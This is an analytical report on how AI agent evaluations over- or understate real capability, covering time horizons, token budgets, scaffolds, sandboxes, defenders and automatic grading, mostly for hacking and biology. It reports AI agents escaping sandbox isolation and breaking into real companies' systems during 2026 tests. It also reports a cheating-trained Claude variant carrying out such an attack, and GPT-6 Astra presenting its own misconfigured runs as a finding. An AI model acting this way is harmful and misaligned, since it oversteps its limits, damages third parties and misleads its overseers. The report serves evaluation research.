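*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the latest models' horizon at about one human working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

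These figures depend on the kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for computer work that relies on reading the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A ten-hour horizon in software would correspond to 6 to 15 minutes of such work. The difficulty of extending a horizon tenfold also depends on its starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

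The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

The horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI estimates the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both the models' capability and the rate of progress.

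### Is the hazard constant?

Ord's half-life proposal offers a way to extend results from short tasks to long ones. An agent's half-life is its 50% horizon h, so its success rate on a task of length t would be

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that failing any link fails the whole. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* tested the idea on a handful of models from METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord judged that close enough, given the noise.

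An agent's half-life is based on its rate of failure for each minute the task would take a human, not its rate of success per token, so an evaluator can't use it to predict what another 10 million tokens would achieve on a given task.

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The parameter was significantly below 1 for every model, which indicates that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton also found that METR's own curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though there was not enough data to determine which to use.

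The choice has little effect on predictions near the horizon but a large effect far from it. The table gives predictions for an agent with a known 50% horizon, using b = 1 for METR's curve.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 20% |
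| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

For someone who wants a reliable assistant, the top row matters, and assuming a constant hazard is a little too optimistic there. The bottom row matters more for dangerous tasks, because an attacker may be content with one success in 15 attempts. A developer who assumed a constant hazard would estimate the chance of success on each attempt at one in a thousand.

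Zhao objects that differences in difficulty between tasks could produce this pattern. The objection applies both to Hamilton's Weibull curves and to METR's curve when b is 1 or less. Repeated runs can test it. If the hazard is constant within every task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If they both succeed more often than that, the hazard must be rising.

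Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, and it did not clearly indicate a falling hazard for any model. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, to avoid errors that runs in the same batch might share, the test indicated a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release and three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks in the newer release that humans had timed, it indicated a rising hazard for none of the ten strongest models.

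Even the clearer results have two possible explanations. Agents may fail more often as a run goes on, perhaps because their errors accumulate, or long tasks may be harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments with longer sequences. In the second case, the hazard need not rise during a run. Results recorded only at the end of a task generally can't distinguish the two explanations. As of late 2026, METR's curve is a reasonable summary of how success falls with task length on METR's tasks, but nobody has established how the hazard changes within a single task.

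### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Evaluators would save a lot of money if they could predict the result at 50 million tokens from runs of 5 million. AISI lists this as an open question and is working on methods for it. A proper test would fit a curve to the early part of some long runs and compare the curve's predictions with the later results, much as the battery analysts held back their measurements at 30 °C.

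The published averages allow a cruder check. On FrontierMath, the six models averaged 62.5% at 10 million tokens, up 11.7 points from about 51% at 1 million. With a constant hazard, they would have reached 99.9%. That estimate is far too high because the average mixes easy and hard problems, and because most of the failed runs ended early with repeated answers.

The AI Security Institute instead found that each doubling of the token budget on its hacking tasks added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. A constant hazard would predict 72% from the same starting point.

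A steady gain per doubling of the token budget makes sense if the tasks in a benchmark need very different numbers of tokens, so that each larger budget is enough for another group of them. But then the slope would change with a different set of tasks, and it is little help in predicting the outcome of any one attack, which might be out of reach at 20 million tokens and likely to succeed at 40 million. The steady gain also can't continue indefinitely, since no success rate can pass 100%.

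Extrapolating a benchmark's average success rate by one doubling of the budget seems reasonable if the curve is still rising steadily. Larger extrapolations quickly become guesses. Suppose the model in the institute's illustration had 1 billion tokens, 20 times the largest budget shown there. Its success rate would be 53% if the gain per doubling held, 99.9% if every remaining task had the same constant chance of being solved per token, and 30% if the remaining tasks were all impossible. A recent model has already used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not.

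## What happens when tools, better scaffolds and network access are added?

To find out how much a tool, a better scaffold or network access helps, evaluators have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. They can't fit a curve, as they can for a token budget, because these additions don't vary by degree.

Running a full set of such comparisons takes a lot of work. In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further effort, without evaluators having to do all of that work themselves. METR wanted scores to reflect "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which covers fine-tuning (further training on examples), prompting, tools and scaffolds. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and then read the transcripts of failed runs to decide what went wrong.

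| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain in the test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and accept what remains |

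A sandbox that is stricter than the evaluator intended also causes spurious failures. Ideally, a second team would try to beat the evaluators' score. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these groups. Since then, researchers have mostly measured the effects of scaffolds, and most of the tasks are harmless ones such as fixing software.

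### The same model in different scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work into planning, carrying out each part and reviewing progress. Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without using tools, then start afresh with the plan and carry it out.

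The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, crashed runs excluded | Level 2, crashed runs excluded | Level 2, crashed runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

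The two Level 2 columns differ because a software fault ended many of the Claude models' runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. With those runs excluded, Opus answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Counting the crashed runs as failures halves this gap. Excluding them probably measures the model's ability better, though the questions on which runs crashed may not have been typical.

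The scaffold may not account for all 28 points. ReAct came with a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. In Starace's statistical model, which covers both levels, Opus's odds of success were about 3.3 times as high with Planner-Actor-Rater as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with planner-then-executor. The planning scaffolds share both a planning step and a set of tools, so either may have helped Opus.

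Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other avoids this problem. It shows that a scaffold that works well for one model can lead evaluators to underestimate another. Gemini scored 86% on Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater, using the same tools. Haiku scored only 23% on Level 1 with planner-then-executor, about half its score with its best scaffold.

These gains did not come from extra computation. On Level 2, agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with planner-then-executor, and they also wrote the most tokens with ReAct. Giving the ReAct agent more tokens would have relaxed a different limit than changing its scaffold did.

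Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family this was true on Level 1 but not on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. Epoch AI has concluded that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in open-source Python projects, it found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. A scaffold may help most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which would explain both findings, since a strong model needs little help with easy tasks and a weak one may fail hard tasks in any scaffold. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities tend to be most interested in tasks at that edge, so their choice of scaffold is likely to matter a lot.

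Earlier comparisons on SWE-bench Verified found differences of a similar size. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) collected scores for three models with two scaffolds each. Claude 3.7 scored 62% with one scaffold and 70% with the other, GPT-4o scored 23% and 33%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 33% and 58%, although DeepSeek itself reported the higher R1 figure. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

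The same benchmark can no longer show such gaps for the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from September, lists seven models that score between 95% and 97% with the same simple scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most five points. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Small scaffold effects on this benchmark are therefore not evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering on harder tasks.

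### Tool errors and other obstacles

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies to report that tool errors account for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. How much fixing the tools would raise an agent's score depends on how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs and tool errors account for half of the other 60%. If every run with a tool error would have succeeded without it, the agent's score without tool errors would be 70%. If those runs would have succeeded as often as the runs that had no tool error (40 out of 70), it would be 57%. If the errors happened mainly on tasks that were too hard for the agent anyway, it would still be close to 40%.

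Agents can also recover from errors. When a tool failed partway through a Level 2 question in Starace's experiment, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 51% with planner-then-executor and 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace suggested that a reviewing step may catch the error, or that a written plan may remain usable after one failed step, but did not test either explanation.

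The better evidence comes from evaluators who removed an obstacle and reran the test. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Attackers would install the packages too, so the original score understated how much the model could help them.

The interface used to reach the model can matter as much as the sandbox. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from a similar change. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools Epoch AI had given them, and each such run counted as a failure.

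Scoring can also make a capable agent look weak. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% on one of METR's test suites, and overly strict marking that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on a test of reproducing scientific results. They also judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench to be faulty, for example because the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of those 25. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed.

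The models were the same for both figures. The figures imply that the models solved only 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts, so the faulty half of the test added almost nothing to the score. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 30%, the average model would have been safely below it with the faulty tasks included and well above it without them.

### Further training and network access

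Controlled comparisons of further training are much rarer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biological and hacking tasks, and Wei and colleagues trained an agent on its own successful attempts. Each experiment tested one team's methods on one or two models, so neither shows how much a better-funded team would gain.

A more recent comparison shows that training can change a result without adding any skill. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simplified simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems. The simulation kept the technical steps easy in order to measure willingness. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%). An evaluator who saw only the production model's score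 of zero might have concluded that it could not do the task, but someone who stole the weights could train the model to be more willing.

No published study appears to compare the same hacking agent with and without internet access on tasks whose solutions are not online. When solutions are online, the comparison is hard to interpret. If an agent scores 30% offline and 60% online, some of the gain may come from documentation and software that would help with any target, and some from finding answers to the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that found the exact answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online write-ups. Epoch AI turns off network access on SWE-bench Verified to keep agents from looking up answers, and notes that evaluators who allow web searches have to keep updating a list of banned sites.

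### Do the gains add up?

Even good measurements of each change alone would not show what happens when an attacker makes several at once. For example, if either a new tool or a better scaffold would raise an agent's success rate from 20% to 40%, the rate with both would depend on how each one helps.

| How the two changes help | Success with both |
|---|---|
| They remove the same obstacle | 40% |
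| Each opens a separate route | 55% |
| Their gains in percentage points add | 60% |
| They remove different obstacles on the same route | 80% |

Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of sandbox runs, and either of two changes, such as better tools or network access, raises that to 40% on its own. If the changes remove independent obstacles, each doubles the success rate, and together they raise it to 80%. If each change instead opens a new route that works 25% of the time, all three routes fail in 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45% of runs, so the success rate is 55%. Evaluators who test the changes separately can't distinguish these cases, because each change produces a 40% success rate in both. If the starting rate is zero, as it often is for dangerous tasks, they can't calculate a multiplier at all.

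Starace's experiment shows that one model's gain from a change of scaffold is a poor guide to another's. Moving from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater added 28 points to Opus's score on Level 2, 6 to Gemini's and 2 to GPT-5.5's. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all five models equally. However, the experiment did not vary tools and scaffolds independently.

It was also hard to predict which tasks a scaffold would help with. Starace expected planner-then-executor to be especially useful on questions with attached documents. The results supported this in one of ten combinations of model and difficulty level and contradicted it in four, and the one supporting result disappeared once Starace excluded crashed runs. With only 16 such questions, this is weak evidence about whether the scaffold helps with documents, but it is a reason to distrust untested predictions.

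Rankings may carry over better than scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the order of the results stayed stable. A stable order helps someone choosing between two models, but a developer who needs to know whether a model is above a danger threshold needs the score.

Evaluators could measure interactions directly by testing every combination of changes. Four on-or-off changes make 16 combinations, and each needs enough runs to give a reliable success rate. In practice, evaluators usually improve everything at once. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that a major upgrade in February 2026 changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but nobody can tell from them which change was responsible. Changing everything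 at once makes sense for an evaluator who wants the highest score the model can reach, but it gives no basis for estimating what the next improvement will add.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents under test at four companies gained network access that the evaluators thought they had ruled out. These accidents are some of the only public evidence of what the agents could do outside the intended limits.

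OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its September assessment adds a fourth.

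Meta followed in August. Its spokesperson said that a model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google's case became public in September, when *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. The break-ins happened in May, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), and Gemini reportedly took no information.

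| Company | What evaluators believed | What was open | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The environment was isolated, except for installing software packages | A way to the internet that OpenAI did not know about | Hugging Face's production systems, and accounts on four other services |
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access | The internet | Outside organisations' systems, in seven runs |
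| Meta | The model had no internet access | The internet | Another company's systems |
| Google | The models had no access to the open web | The open web | Three companies' systems |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access open in the Meta and Anthropic cases, whereas in OpenAI's case the agent gained access by itself. OpenAI's case is therefore also evidence about the models' ability to get past isolation.

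These incidents show that the models could break into at least some real systems. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". In its multi-day tests on hardened software, GPT-5.6 never produced a complete working attack on its own. In the incident, however, OpenAI's models found and exploited unknown weaknesses in production systems. The two results are compatible because the targets were different and the stronger prototype took part in the incident. Together they show that a model's failure against one set of targets is poor evidence of how models will perform against others on the internet.

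Anthropic's cases required less skill. Anthropic reports that the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques and did not exploit any complex vulnerabilities. In one of them, the model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. An agent online can look for an easier target than the one it would be given in a sandbox. If one system in 9,000 is weak enough, an agent given a single random target has a 1 in 9,000 chance of success, but an agent that can examine 9,000 random targets has a 63% chance of finding at least one weak system. This large effect of network access requires no improvement in the agent's hacking ability.

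The incidents don't isolate the effect of network access. Anthropic's runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's models used a substantial amount of computation getting online. A much shorter run with the same access might have achieved nothing.

The incidents also do not give a success rate. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that had reached other organisations' systems, or one in 23,500. It later found a seventh among runs with access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of one in 69 million. This rate is about 3,000 times lower only because the wider search added transcripts that had nothing to do with the question. The relevant denominator is the number of runs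 in which access was open and the agent had a reason to use it. Seven incidents would be a rate of 7% if there were 100 such runs, or 0.07% if there were 10,000.

The count of incidents may also be too low. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Companies that searched their records less thoroughly could have missed similar cases. NPR (2026) reports that Meta would not give details of what its model did.

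Combining the companies' cases would not solve the problem, because the cases aren't independent. The same firm, Irregular, set up the environments for the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models mainly believed they were in simulations when they were acting in the real world. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were also repeats of a single evaluation, and in all four the model attacked the same organisation.

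Anthropic later built simulated versions of its incidents and ran them many times, which makes it possible to calculate how often models act harmfully. In 150 runs of a capture-the-flag scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates measure willingness to take harmful actions, not ability to break into real systems. They are also probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

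The conditions in the incidents also differed from those of an ordinary release. Anthropic's models ran without the cybersecurity filters used on its released models, and the company found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a related case from July, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and the model took unauthorised actions there. UK AISI had turned the filters off and describes the combination of conditions as "not reflective" of how the public gets access to such models. The conditions are closer to those that someone who stole the model's weights would have.

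Companies could turn such incidents into better evidence by publishing how many runs had open network access, how many of the agents in those runs tried to reach outside systems, and how many succeeded. They would also need to correct earlier scores from runs that evaluators recorded as offline but in which the agent could reach the internet.

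## When does a sandbox overstate what an agent can do in the world?

A sandbox can also make a dangerous task easier than it would be in the real world. Designers of test networks often leave out the people who would defend a real network, tell the agent exactly what to look for, and plant the weaknesses it needs. In other tests, the materials are tidy and a program grades the answer. An agent that succeeds under these conditions may still fail against a real company or in a real laboratory.

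### What Mythos Preview did, and what its targets lacked

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on capture-the-flag tasks and two simulated networks. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also used The Last Ones, in which the agent must go from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

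The institute concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself, once someone had given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because its test networks lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and had no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms.

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a probability d of detecting and stopping the agent at each step. An agent that never makes a technical mistake succeeds with probability (1 − d)³². The last column of the table assumes that the agent attacks 20 similar companies and that the outcomes are independent.

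| Chance of being stopped at each step | Success against one company | Success against at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the sandbox) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 99% |
| 10% | 3% | 50% |

If each step carries a 5% chance of detection, the sandbox overstates the threat to any one company by a factor of five, but it hardly overstates the threat from a criminal who will settle for any of the 20. Real detection rates would vary from step to step and depend on how carefully the agent behaved. The April test gave Mythos Preview no reason to be careful, so its results don't show how often defenders would have caught the model or how well it could have avoided them.

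### Tests with defences

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares an AI attacker's results on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when nobody defended them and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender reduced the number of machines taken over from all 16 to none. The defender was less effective in a scenario based on a large company, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

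Defenders can clearly matter a great deal, but these figures may exaggerate their effect. Sessions on the first two networks ended after 60 minutes, so a score of zero means only that the defence held for an hour. In one of the strategies tested, the defender had full control of every machine and could change settings across the network at once, which few security teams could do without disrupting the business. The quality of the defender also mattered. In the company scenario, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the stronger defender, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the military and company scenarios.

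In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute also let models attack a copy of its own research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route to that data for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but more advanced monitoring flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. The exercise tested whether the systems would detect an attack, but not whether anyone would have stopped it in time.

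The same exercise shows how easily evaluators could overcount successes. When models only read the platform's source code, they reported the most "high" and "critical" flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or could not be exploited in practice. Telling which flaws were real required trying to exploit them or having an expert review them.

By December the institute had a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

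This result largely answers the objection that models succeed only by finding weaknesses evaluators hid for them. The test still differed from a real attack in other ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, the models' safeguards were off, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 12 runs were also against the same network. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time on Zero Energy, but they provide much less evidence about other networks.

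Zero Energy also shows that a sandbox can be harder than parts of the world. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy but took part in the Hugging Face break-in. However, the stronger prototype may have done most of the work in that break-in.

### When a program marks the work

Automatic scoring can overstate ability because a program checks only what its author specified. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of its work could be accepted as it stood. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and others, which found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's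 automatic tests. At that rate, an agent that scored 70% would have produced acceptable solutions to about 35% of the tasks. However, a human programmer would normally get a chance to respond to the reviewer's objections, and an agent given the same chance might fix many of its rejected solutions.

This gap probably matters less for hacking than for ordinary programming. An intruder's code can be untidy and undocumented as long as it gains access, and the target's response clearly shows when it has. The gap is likely to be larger for tasks in which success is hard to recognise, such as planning an experiment, because an answer that sounds right may score well but fail in practice.

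Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, using the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results would not have predicted this gap, because the two models are roughly level on it.

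In the earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

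Those results slightly understate what models can do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If evaluators retire tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make models look far from ready.

Two other tests use work that clients or employers might pay for. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so some of the improvement may have come from elicitation. In AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, models have to find a project's requirements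 in thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

A model can score as low as 3% and still get most of each task right. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, it meets all 20 in only 4% of attempts (0.85²⁰). Whether such a model is dangerous depends on who is using it. An expert can spot and fix the three failures in a typical attempt, while a novice may not know that anything is missing.

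### Novices with AI in the laboratory

Researchers have studied the difference between a written test and the real task most directly in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without biology expertise computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models and the internet were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On most of the benchmarks that also had expert scores, the novices with models did better than the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

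*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied the question in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models and the internet or with the internet alone, on tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

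The two trials had different tasks and participants, so the difference between written and practical work may not fully explain the difference in their results. Still, they suggest that a large advantage on written tasks can shrink a great deal in the lab, where people need manual skill and may not learn for days that a step has failed. An evaluator who had only the first result could greatly overestimate how much the models helped a novice with the physical work.

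The laboratory trial does not rule out a substantial effect, because its completion rates correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

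### Which causes match the military tests?

The National Research Council's panel gave four causes for over-optimistic developmental tests of military systems, and each has some counterpart in tests of AI agents.

| Cause in developmental tests | Counterpart in tests of AI agents | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy systems or countermeasures | No defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Closely |
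| Operators know the sequence of events in advance | Evaluators name the goal and may plant a route to it | Partly, since the agent must still find the route |
| Some functions are only modelled or simulated | Simulated networks, or written questions in place of laboratory work | Closely |
| Highly trained operators | Evaluators who are skilled at getting results from models | Only if the real user is less skilled |

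The comparison between operators can go the other way, because a professional hacking group may be better at using an AI agent than the people who tested it. The panel's four causes don't include automatic scoring or tidy inputs.

The existing sandbox runs included no defenders, just as the developmental tests never included a moving turret. Reweighting the sandbox runs can't show how an agent would perform against defenders, so evaluators have to add them to the test.

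### Why the two errors don't cancel

A sandbox result can be too low because the agent lacked resources and too high because the task was too easy. It is tempting to treat these errors as roughly offsetting and take the score at face value. In the notation used earlier, p(x_S) is the success rate in the sandbox and p(x_D) the rate in deployment. They are related by

p(x_D) = p(x_S) × G × L,

where G is the gain from extra resources and L is the loss from obstacles that the sandbox left out, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The errors cancel only if G × L happens to equal 1. Nothing pushes the product towards that value, because G depends mainly on the attacker and L mainly on the target.

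Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of sandbox runs. A well-funded attacker's budget and scaffold double its success rate, and a good security team cuts it to a fifth.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with the evaluators' resources | 30% | 6% |
| Well-funded attacker | 60% | 12% |

The sandbox score is right in only one of the four cases. Averaging the table wouldn't help much, because attackers choose their targets and many will choose undefended ones.

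The sandbox score also limits which way the error can go. If an agent succeeds in every sandbox run, its success rate in deployment can only be the same or lower. If its true sandbox success rate is zero, its rate in deployment can only be the same or higher, and missing defenders can't have inflated the sandbox rate. Developers rely on failed attempts when they argue that a model is safe to release, so they can take little reassurance from the ways a sandbox is too easy. Those ways matter much more for interpreting a high success rate, such as 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy.

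Between these extremes, whether a sandbox is more likely to overstate or understate what an agent can do depends on who is using the agent and for what. The following are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Actor and task | Error likely to be larger | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled group attacking downloaded software | Understatement | It can retry on copies that nobody is defending |
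| Criminals attacking any weakly defended company | Understatement | They can try many targets, and few will have active defenders |
| State attacking one well-defended network | Unclear | It has large resources but may get only one chance |
| Novice attacking one well-defended company | Overstatement | Defenders can stop the attack, and the novice may not know how to recover |
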